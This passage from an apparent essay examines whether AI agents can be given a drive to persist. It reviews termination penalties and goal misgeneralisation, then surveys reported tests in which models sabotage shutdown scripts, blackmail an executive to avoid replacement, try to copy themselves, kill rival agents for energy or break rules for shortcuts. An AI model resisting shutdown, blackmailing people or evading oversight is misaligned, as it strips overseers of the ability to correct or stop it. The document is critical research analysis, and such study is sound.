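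Richard Ngo replied that this was a good argument against suddenly killing people but not against gradually automating their work away. He added that many rulers have met their need for cheap labour by enslaving people. Donald Hobson, another commenter, argued that an AI would soon stop relying on chips made by humans. He thought it could accept robots that took ten times as long as people to do a job, because even a million years is short on a cosmic timescale.

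These replies seem right about the long run. Neyer himself went on to describe an AI that keeps people alive until it can replace them. He suggested watching for a sealed data centre whose machines repair everything inside it and need only discarded electronics from outside. In Lo and Zhao's model, the incentive to help people can disappear well before AI can manage without them.

Requiring the agent to survive for ever makes the premise harder to sustain. An agent that can't outlive humanity is exposed to any risk of human extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters wiping out humanity is less than 1 in 870,000 a year. If any part of that risk stayed constant, a dependent agent would have no chance of surviving for ever. It would have to make humanity steadily safer or stop needing it. If it only had to survive for 100 years, it would have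 much less reason to do either, because the same risk would add up to no more than about 0.01 per cent.

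## Whether training can give an agent such an axiom

A designer who could write an agent's utility function could add a survival penalty in one line. Training only adjusts a network's weights until its behaviour scores well on a set of tasks, and the network may learn that behaviour without acquiring the goal its designers intended.

Suppose a company wants the calendar program to value its own persistence. It runs thousands of practice weeks, and whenever the program lets its login expire, it ends the run early with a bad score. The trained program renews its login on time. It may now want to keep running, it may only want a valid login, or it may have learned a habit that involves no wants. All three lead to the same behavior in the practice weeks and to different behavior only in new situations, such as when the owner tries to delete the program.

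Practice runs also never include the program's permanent end, which is what the axiom is about. However badly a run ends, the company starts another with the same network, so at best the program learns to avoid the end of a run.

### Running past the coin

The standard demonstration of this problem is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it has to dodge enemies and reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for touching the coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end and missed it. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but it used them to pursue a goal that nobody had chosen.

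The agents made this mistake less often when the coin's position varied in more of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin even though every training level had the coin at the end. It kept learning in the new levels, but without reward information.

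To teach a survival goal in the same way, a company would have to put the program through many kinds of shutdown, including shutdown by its owner, and reward it for avoiding all of them. That might well work, but the company would be training the program to stop its owner from turning it off.

Even selecting directly for persistence can produce a trick that works in a particular environment, which is much narrower than a goal of persisting. In one version of the simulated Petri dish in *Artificial Id*, a rough guidance signal already pulled each body close to the food. The controllers that persisted learned to push backwards with a nearly constant force. This kept the body too slow to change its heading, so it settled just inside the feeding zone. A hand-written program that steered by the sensors did better.

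### A penalty for termination

The most direct way to impose persistence is to subtract a penalty K from the reward whenever the agent's existence ends. The success of this method depends on all the other rewards, since lowering them can make an agent prefer death.

Suppose the program gets a reward of 0.1 at every step, and its discount rate is 0.9, so that each step counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. Carrying on for ever is then worth

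0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

Termination brings no further rewards and is worth 0, so the program chooses to carry on. Suppose 0.2 is subtracted from every reward, perhaps to account for computing time, so that each reward falls from 0.1 to −0.1. With a discount rate of 0.9, carrying on is then worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, and the program chooses termination. A penalty K on termination prevents this only if K is greater than 1. With a discount rate of 0.99, carrying on would be worth −10, and K would have to be greater than 10. A penalty of 5 would therefore be enough at a discount rate of 0.9 but not at 0.99.

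Martin and colleagues proved a general version of this for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If no reward is negative and the agent has something to gain by living, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. They also showed that, for such an agent, death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every step has zero reward. If the designer also subtracted 0.2 a step in that state, death would be worth −2, and the program would again choose to carry on, which is worth −1. Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, because an agent trained with them might destroy itself once it became able to.

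A penalty also affects an agent's choices only to the extent that the agent expects to incur it. As AIXI grew more confident of its own survival, the penalty would therefore have less effect. Only its own death could prove it wrong, and it can't learn from that. If K is 1,000 and the agent's estimate of a danger falls from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, the expected penalty falls from 10 to 0.01, even if the actual danger hasn't changed. This happens only with risks the agent has taken and survived, so an agent that never goes near a cliff can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

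Trained networks have an advantage here because training continues after a run in which the agent is destroyed, so the network can still learn from it. After release, an agent that is permanently destroyed can't learn from its destruction.

### Agents that care only about surviving

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe an idealised agent that has something like the axiom as its entire utility function. The environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. At every step, this "survival agent" gets a utility of 1 if its code matches the original, and 0 otherwise. It explores only as far as that helps it avoid danger, and in some environments it stops exploring. Suppose one of its two actions deletes it for a single step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never tries the action again, so it never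 finds out if the action later becomes harmless.

This utility function would be a poor fit for a trained network. Every training step changes the weights, so a network with the goal of keeping its original code would have reason to avoid further training. A designer would have to specify which changes still count as survival, and a company that retrains its models every few months would need a definition broad enough to include repeated retraining.

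Ring and Orseau also argue that an agent can end up behaving like a survival agent without being rewarded for surviving. Their example is an agent that maximises its reward and has access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter what it observes, including the reward. The agent sets its reward permanently to the maximum. After that, only a change to the code that operates the box can lower the reward, so maximising reward and preserving its code require the same actions. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument rather than a full proof, and they make it for an agent that already knows its environment and can turn into only one other program, a simple one that does the same thing at every step. They also find that an agent that seeks knowledge is an exception, because it learns nothing from inputs it has chosen and so gains nothing from the box.

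The argument requires an agent whose goal is the reward signal itself. Turner, who led the work showing that most reward functions favour staying switched on, has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. Clark applies the same caution to the whole family of theorems. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin, the only thing that had ever earned it a reward.

### Constraints and filters

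Constrained reinforcement learning treats survival as a limit on risk instead of a quantity to trade off. Let J(π) be the expected task reward of a policy π, and R(π) the probability that the agent becomes permanently irrelevant within T periods. The problem is to maximise J(π) subject to R(π) ≤ δ. A common method uses the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[R(π) − δ], with λ ≥ 0,

and alternates between two steps. One adjusts the policy to raise L. The other replaces λ with

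max(0, λ + η[R(π) − δ]),

where η sets the size of the step. If δ is 0.1 per cent, the measured risk is 0.6 per cent and η is 200, then λ goes up by 1. It keeps rising while the risk is too high and falls when the risk is below the limit.

At any moment, λ acts like the penalty K, but the designer doesn't have to guess its size. This solves the problem of shifted rewards. If someone subtracts 0.2 from every reward and the program starts ending its own runs, λ rises until the program stops ending them.

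The guarantee covers only the average over the training situations, and it holds only if training finds a policy that meets the limit. An average risk of 0.1 per cent could mean a 10 per cent risk in one situation out of every hundred and no risk in the rest. The company would also need about 3,000 runs in a row without a loss to be 95 per cent confident that the average risk is below 0.1 per cent. Because λ is part of the training process and not of the agent, the company ships only the policy, which may have met the limit for any of the reasons that made the program renew its login.

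An external filter is a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that would push the risk above δ. This avoids the question of what the agent wants. The filter also works in new situations, as long as it predicts the consequences of actions correctly. *Artificial Id* recommends a similar division, in which the adaptive drive can change what the system attempts and an outside authority decides which attempts may go ahead.

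A filter can only forbid actions, so it would stop the calendar program from deleting its own files but wouldn't get it to renew its login. This is an advantage for a company that wants a durable product people can still switch off, because a ban on deleting itself gives the program no reason to interfere with its owner. But the program hasn't acquired the axiom, and it would behave differently if somebody removed the filter.

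### A principle in words

A company could also write the axiom as a sentence, such as "preserve your ability to act", and have another model grade answers during training by how well they fit it. This selects behaviour just as a numerical reward does, but the grader may also misinterpret the sentence. Alternatively, the company could put the sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. This leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect depends on how reliably the model follows its instructions.

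In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a goal unrelated to survival. In a simulation, models managed a portfolio of shares under a system prompt that told them to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to favour low emissions. Over 30 steps, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its goal, but the newer models hardly did. When the newer models took over from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to maximising profit.

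In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions partway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better at switching when it reasoned before acting.

Both failures would matter for a survival principle. An agent could pick up carelessness about its survival from a predecessor's records, or keep protecting itself after its operators had deleted the principle. Newer models may well hold to their goals more firmly than these models, which all date from 2025 or earlier. But Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that does so may also be harder to correct.

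### The goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar model trained agents using what they call the training-compatible goal set. This is the set of reward functions under which, in every state the agent visited during training, the action it takes has the highest expected reward. For CoinRun, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

If shutdown never came up in training, we can swap its reward with that of any other unvisited state, and the goal will still fit the training. Suppose a goal assigns 50 to shutdown, which the agent can reach only once, and 3 to another unvisited state, where it can stay forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in that state is worth ten times a single visit, or 30, so shutdown is better. After the swap, shutdown is worth 3 and staying is worth 500, so staying is better.

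Each of these n states allows one such swap, so if training picks a compatible goal at random, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1). The counting method comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which extended the earlier theorem about optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions.

The result assumes that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is picked at random, and that the agent is far-sighted. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that no rewards are negative, and that the agent cannot return to familiar states.

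The assumption about negative rewards is important. Suppose the goal assigns −5 to shutdown and −3 to the other state. Shutdown gives −5 once, and staying gives a total of −30. After the swap, shutdown gives −3 and staying gives −50. The agent chooses shutdown both times, for the same reason that Martin and colleagues' agent did when its rewards were negative.

The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the most doubtful, as Thorstad's example of the albino snake suggests. Tarsney holds that results that depend on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to instrumental convergence. Clark, who is more sympathetic, stresses that this result is a theorem, not an experiment, and that nobody yet knows whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as undesirable.

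The same model implies that a termination penalty may not affect behaviour in cases that training didn't cover. If the company penalised the calendar program for letting its login expire, and deletion never came up, then the goals compatible with training can assign any value to deletion. The program would probably still avoid deletion because there are so many alternatives to it, but the penalty would play no part in that. A network might also generalise from expired logins to deletion, as people would, but then its goal wouldn't be a random pick from the compatible set. The company would have to test whether the network had generalised in this way.

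### How stable language models' preferences are

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, which is disputed for language models. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that a utility function fits models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and that the fit is better for larger models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar ran a harder test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They built 100 ladders of seven statements, each describing a more desirable outcome than the one below it, and had models choose between each statement and 30 others from outside the ladder. For example, a model that would rather save ten species than build a museum should also rather save twenty species than build the museum.

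Across 16 model configurations, choices followed the order of the whole ladder 59.5 per cent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on did best, at 80.1 per cent. Reasoning raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, but larger models weren't reliably better, and the middle GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest.

The test is severe, because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If the six steps were independent, a score of 59.5 per cent would mean that each step went in the right direction about 92 per cent of the time. But a model whose choices didn't change between steps would also pass, and Opus 4.6's choices changed fairly little, so its score may be misleadingly high. The models evidently have preferences, but these aren't precise enough to fit a single utility function. Ajayi and colleagues appear to have left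 out the outcomes about self-preservation, so their result bears on survival only indirectly.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that a model's preferences also depend on what it is doing. They gave five models the same choices in several contexts: with no particular task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad ranking of kinds of outcome stayed much the same. But the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47, and self-preservation was one of the areas most sensitive to context. Some of this variation may reflect what suits a Reddit post, for example, more than what the model prefers.

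The survival penalty K is an exchange rate of this kind. In one setting, a program might give up its whole task to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of being lost. If K were lower by a factor of 2.47 in another setting, the program would do so there only if the risk were above about 1 in 400. A designer who needed the program to stay within a fixed tolerance would have to allow for the setting where it is least cautious.

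*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to tell a wrong goal from the lack of a consistent one. It divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, as when a calendar program never renews its backups. Variance is inconsistency between attempts, as when the program renews them on some days but not others for no apparent reason. In a synthetic test, variance became the larger part of the error as models grew. If the same is true of real agents, their failures to protect themselves will look more like accidents than like a decision to stop existing.

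### Agents without fixed goals

Some people doubt that learned agents will pursue fixed goals at all. Humans plan well, but their aims change with age, circumstances and argument. It isn't obvious why training should produce a single permanent goal that governs everything an agent does. A network might instead have many tendencies that become active in different situations, with one set for arranging meetings and another for answering complaints.

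One common reply is that a capable agent would end this instability because it has a reason to keep its current goals. This explains why an agent would protect a goal it already has, but not how it acquired a goal worth protecting. Another reply correctly points out that even a temporary aim gives an agent a reason to survive, but that reason lasts only as long as the aim.

Reasoning could make an agent's goals more stable or less stable. An agent that works on long projects has to keep asking what each task is for, and it may eventually ask the same about its instruction to persist. It might decide that survival is its highest goal. It might equally decide that the company wanted it to survive only so that it could be useful, and that it should therefore accept deletion once it stops being useful.

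Inconsistency matters more for a persistence axiom than for most goals, because permanent irrelevance can't be undone. A program that neglects the calendar one day in a hundred can catch up the next day. But if it faces 200 occasions on which it could be lost for good, and has a 99 per cent chance of protecting itself each time, its chance of surviving them all is only about 13 per cent. Training could therefore produce an agent that resists shutdown nearly every time and still doesn't satisfy the axiom.

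## What tests of current models show

In tests, language models sometimes interfere with their own shutdown, mostly when being shut down would stop them from finishing a task. The earliest tests asked models about their preferences. In questionnaires from 2023, Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback made models more inclined to avoid shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which recounts these results, cautions that choosing to stay on doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive. Later researchers gave models tools and observed what they did.

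### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known test in 2025. Partway through a list of maths problems, a model learned that asking for the next one would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Chin reports that in the first trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. That fell to 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

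The full study covered 13 models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with the task, and to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Chin reports a rate of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under a strong instruction. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and its place in the prompt, so Thorstad's and Chin's figures may come from different versions of the test.

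Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models may simply not have known which instruction came first. Someone had told them to solve the problems, and shutting down would prevent that. The Google DeepMind team rebuilt the test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
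|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say that a shutdown may come and to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions also say that shutdown takes priority, and how to accept it | 100% |
| As above, but the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The 7 per cent isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because Google DeepMind counted any delay as a failure, even if the model only looked at some files first.

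Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. It mentioned finishing the task or saving progress in every run where Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning. In 89 per cent of those runs, it also raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown message was the real puzzle. Sometimes Gemini did nothing, apparently because it treated doing nothing as the way to accept the shutdown.

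With no failures in a thousand runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent, for that wording only. Some resistance remained under Palisade's own clarified instructions, which also worked less well in the Google DeepMind version of the test. The team accepts that a mild preference for survival could exist, and that resistance could return in a modified test.

Their result doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning. A commenter argued that a model can recognise that shutdown would block its task and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model resists a shutdown because it would stop the current task, from a general form, in which training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the narrow form and obedience to instructions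 were enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that the narrow form is the whole basis of the worry, since a model that thinks harder will notice that survival helps with more and more tasks.

The commenter seems right about the theory, because Omohundro's chess robot also starts with one particular goal. But then a model has reason to resist only while it is needed to achieve that goal, and the models did comply once they had finished the maths.

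### Replacement threats and conflicting goals

Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models would harm the company they worked for. According to Chin, the researchers gave 16 models from several developers an ordinary business goal and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the 16 resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers removed the less harmful options. Telling them not to do so reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

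The researchers also tested the threat to the model separately from the conflict between its goal and the company's. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that either could trigger harmful behaviour, as could both together. When a goal conflict alone triggers the behaviour, no survival motive is needed to explain it. Harmful behaviour triggered by the threat of replacement alone comes closer to self-preservation, but only if the replacement would pursue the model's goal equally well. Otherwise, the model has a reason to resist because being replaced would make its goal less likely to be achieved.

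Another problem is that the model may simply be continuing a story, since an affair and a shutdown deadline turn up in the same inbox. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning. This counts against that explanation but isn't decisive, because a model playing a part would also write as if the situation were real.

These results describe older models, and Chin reports that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. In a follow-up from May 2026, Anthropic trained Claude on examples of safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. If the stories helped reduce blackmail, earlier exposure to stories about badly behaved AIs may have contributed to it.

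Anthropic has since found other harmful behaviour in tests of AI agents, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin takes this to mean that the motive to defend a goal persists and shows up in new forms. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model that helps with fraud may just be too compliant.

Results from OpenAI's o1, published with its system card in December 2024, were much less dramatic. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that it would soon be replaced. The model tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of runs. Apollo presented this as a test of o1's capabilities rather than its tendencies.

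### Agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, asked whether models would try to survive without being told to. They put agents based on eight models into a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation of creatures competing for food. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, used energy with every action, and died when they ran out. They could look for food, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

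In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Standing still used one unit a step, so killing the other agent could roughly double the killer's remaining time. Agents based on GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and those based on the two Gemini models in 50 per cent. Agents based on the other five models never attacked, and those based on one of the five, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83 per cent of trials.

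Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. The researchers therefore suggest that GPT-4o's original aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the original prompt already described a grid with energy sources and coordinates, which doesn't sound much like real life. The extra sentence may only have changed the kind of character GPT-4o was imitating.

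The samples are also small. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five of the six trials to one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time.

Another test put survival in conflict with a task. The agents had 20 steps to collect a treasure to the north and were warned that crossing the poison on the way would soon kill them. In a control version, the path was safe. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in every control trial, but in only a third of trials when the path was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions.

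Turning back may not show that survival overrode the instruction, because the models might have failed to reach the treasure either way. The three models that always entered the poison advanced only about half as far as they did on the safe path, so the poison seems to have killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that cares only about the treasure has no reason to enter poison that will kill it on the way. A better test would let the agent collect the treasure and then die.

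Sensible play and imitation of human writing explain these results better than a survival drive does. The prompt in the starvation test set no goal, but it explained how to gain energy, kill and die, and most people given those rules would assume the aim was to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. GPT-4.1 never attacked and always walked into the poison, which would be odd if training had turned that reasoning into a strong drive in every model.

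Prompts can also change how such agents treat one another. In *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a community of 25 GPT-4o agents had to consume resources every day to stay alive. Its population quickly collapsed when prompts removed the agents' benevolence.

### Tests from 2026

Newer tests use tasks closer to ordinary work and more control conditions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) examined when models break rules because doing so is useful. Ten models each did seven office and software tasks, such as finishing an analysis before the company retired the computer they were using. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or interfering with a shutdown control. Each model did eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

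The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The different versions help to explain why it happened:

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Make the official procedure impossible to complete | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rule against it vague | +4.8 |
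| Say that success is critical | 0.0 |
| Add existential stakes to critical ones | −0.5 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

Whether the models took a shortcut depended on what it could achieve, and dramatic language made almost no difference. This is good evidence for narrow instrumental reasoning but weaker evidence about self-preservation, because most of the shortcuts had nothing to do with keeping the model running. GLM-5.1, for example, took 500 credits from another team's budget to stop a cloud service being slowed down. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced shortcut-taking from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18.

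The largest of these tests, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and asked seven models to respond. Two sets of recordings came from the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the third came from real developers' conversations. The test used 50 recordings from each set, six kinds of request and ten insertion points, for a total of 63,000 trials across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine.

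Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the real conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B did worst, at 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in all three settings.

Non-compliance rates were much higher in earlier runs without signatures. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply 47.5 per cent of the time, Kimi K3 29.1 per cent and Fable 5 23 per cent. Most of these models carried on working. Signatures may not account for all of the improvement, since the later version also told the models exactly which responses they could give.

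An unsigned request to a model may be fake, which is a good reason to doubt it. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown orders in files the models read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Qwen obeyed none, but it was also the model most likely to ignore genuine requests on Terminal-Bench.

Doubt can't explain every refusal, because 61 per cent of the failures in the real conversations came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi treated a warning about its budget as a reason to apply its fix quickly. Others agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

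Non-compliance also varied with the type of request. In the real conversations, the rate was 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop work, which didn't mention ending the program, and only 0.4 per cent for an emergency order from a human overseer to terminate immediately. A strong survival motive should produce the opposite pattern, although the overseer's order also carried more authority.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher out of 1, while the real conversations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine use. Non-compliance was still rare in those conversations, which is mildly reassuring. But the trials recorded only a model's response to a request, so a model that had talked its operator out of making one would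 have passed. The prompt also supplied the goals, and a model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, report far higher rates, but they measured something different. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with a slightly better one. Each model considered the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the current system when assigned that role, but replacing it when assigned the role of the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4, and most models scored above 40 per cent.

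A model that chose by coin toss would score 25 per cent, but it would make the opposite reversal just as often. Migliarini and colleagues found that the opposite reversal was extremely rare, so the models were favouring whichever system they were playing.

That needn't be self-preservation, since a model that argued for whichever side it was assigned would show the same pattern. A model that promotes the proposed replacement isn't protecting a system already in use. The bias was strongest when the two systems differed by less than two percentage points, and more reasoning reduced it. Switching Qwen3-30B from its standard to its reasoning version cut the rate from 77 to 33 per cent. Telling models that the replacement was a continuation of themselves also reduced the bias. This could be because they favour some form of continuity or because it weakened their tendency to argue for one side.

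### Rival explanations

Researchers find these behaviours by looking for them, so nobody knows how common they are in ordinary use. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions this criticism and adds another, that alarming behaviour often has an innocent explanation. *Model Incrimination* likewise argues that behaviour alone can't establish that a model is misaligned, since a model may just be confused. At least five explanations could account for resistance to shutdown, and they predict different results:

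| Explanation | Resistance should be strongest when | Resistance should stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning: the model works out that it can't achieve its goal while off | Staying on is the only way to achieve the goal | Another system will achieve the goal equally well |
| Learned final preference: training has made the model value its own survival for its own sake | Shutdown is permanent | Something it values more is at stake; finishing the task makes no difference |
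| Role-play: the model acts as it expects a character to act | The prompt tells a dramatic story or gives it a threatened role | The same choice comes up in ordinary work |
| Instruction ambiguity: the model doesn't know which instruction to follow | Instructions conflict, or their source is doubtful | Someone it trusts states a clear priority |
| Task persistence: the model tends to carry on with work it has started | It has work left to do | The work is finished or cancelled |

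The shutdown tests mostly support the explanation that models resist because they persist with tasks under ambiguous instructions. Clear instructions about priorities removed most of the resistance in Palisade's test and all of it in Google DeepMind's, and models complied once the task was over. Biyani and colleagues found the lowest non-compliance when they told the model that somebody had cancelled the task, though that request also didn't order the model to terminate. Palisade has plausibly suggested that training on maths and coding may teach models to work around obstacles because it rewards correct answers.

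But the evidence on task persistence is mixed. If models resist in order to finish the task, they might resist more as they get closer to the end. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2 per cent in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked around the middle and then fell, partly because models became less likely to treat late requests as suspicious.

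The best evidence for instrumental reasoning comes from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, who found that usefulness made a large difference. In the shutdown tests, instrumental reasoning is hard to distinguish from task persistence, because both give a model a reason to stay on until it has finished. Role-play best fits the behavior of the starving agents and the results of the two-role test, and it probably contributed to the blackmail.

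A final preference for survival has the least support. The best evidence for it is that models in Palisade's test resisted more when they learned that they would never run again. But the models in Google DeepMind's test complied every time, even though they expected to be wiped, and their instructions were so clear that a weak preference might not have affected their behavior. Chin notes that none of the three groups behind the 2024 and 2025 tests claims that today's models have a stake in their own existence.

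Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California found that some models also protect other models. The researchers suggested that these models might be copying the way people protect loved ones or strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to care about its own survival.

Most current models will stop if a trusted person clearly tells them to. A persistence axiom would make them value their own survival for its own sake, which is the motive these tests have found the least evidence for.

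### A test that would separate them

Existing tests usually change several things at once. When a shutdown interrupts a task, the model cannot finish its work, has conflicting instructions and is about to be shut down. A better experiment would vary these separately and use recordings of ordinary work, so that the model had no dramatic story to act out.

To test for a final preference for survival, researchers could wait until a model had no work left, then let it choose between permanent deletion and continuing to run idle, making clear that either was allowed. Continuing would have a small drawback, such as a slightly worse result for the user. If the model regularly chose to continue anyway, it would seem to value survival for its own sake. Choosing deletion would show only that it valued survival less than the benefit to the user, so the researchers would have to vary the size of the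 drawback. They would also need thousands of runs to detect a model that resisted deletion only rarely.

A test in which another system takes over the work would separate instrumental reasoning from task persistence. Suppose a calendar program is halfway through arranging a week when its owner tells it that an equally good program will finish the job. A program whose only goal is to get the week arranged has no reason to resist, but one that has learned to finish what it starts may keep working.

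The researchers should also try shutting down something other than the model. The calendar program might depend on a separate mail server, for instance, and the owner could switch off the server but leave the program running. If the program protected the server as strongly as itself, it would seem to be trying to complete the task. If it protected itself more, even when both shutdowns would set the calendar back equally, that would be much better evidence of self-preservation than a model's refusal to stop in the middle of a maths test.

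## Whether the axiom holds under optimisation pressure

Even if a designer manages to give an agent a persistence axiom, the axiom still has to withstand optimisation pressure, which is how hard a training process or an agent searches for whatever scores highest on its objective. A strong search may find ways to persist that the designer never considered and wouldn't have wanted.

### The paused game

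Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes a program for playing old Nintendo games that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing just before the next piece would have ended the game and never resuming. Murphy had recorded himself playing each game briefly. The program picked out numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up as he played, such as the score, and then searched for button presses that made them go up. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces as fast as it could, probably because placing one earns a few points, and it never completed a line.

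The paused program satisfies the axiom. It isn't permanently irrelevant, because it could resume at any moment and affect what happens next, although it would then lose. But the point of the game is to clear lines, and the program can't do that while it is paused.

Murphy hadn't told the program to survive. Discussing another game, he suggests that pausing probably looked like modest progress because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. In Bubble Bobble, the program wasted its early lives because dying looked like a quick way to reach the corner of the screen. It played more carefully on its last life, and once paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until its search found a good move.

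### Reliance as a measure of relevance

A designer who wants an agent to stay relevant by being useful needs a proxy for relevance, a measurable quantity used in place of it. An obvious proxy is how much people rely on the agent.

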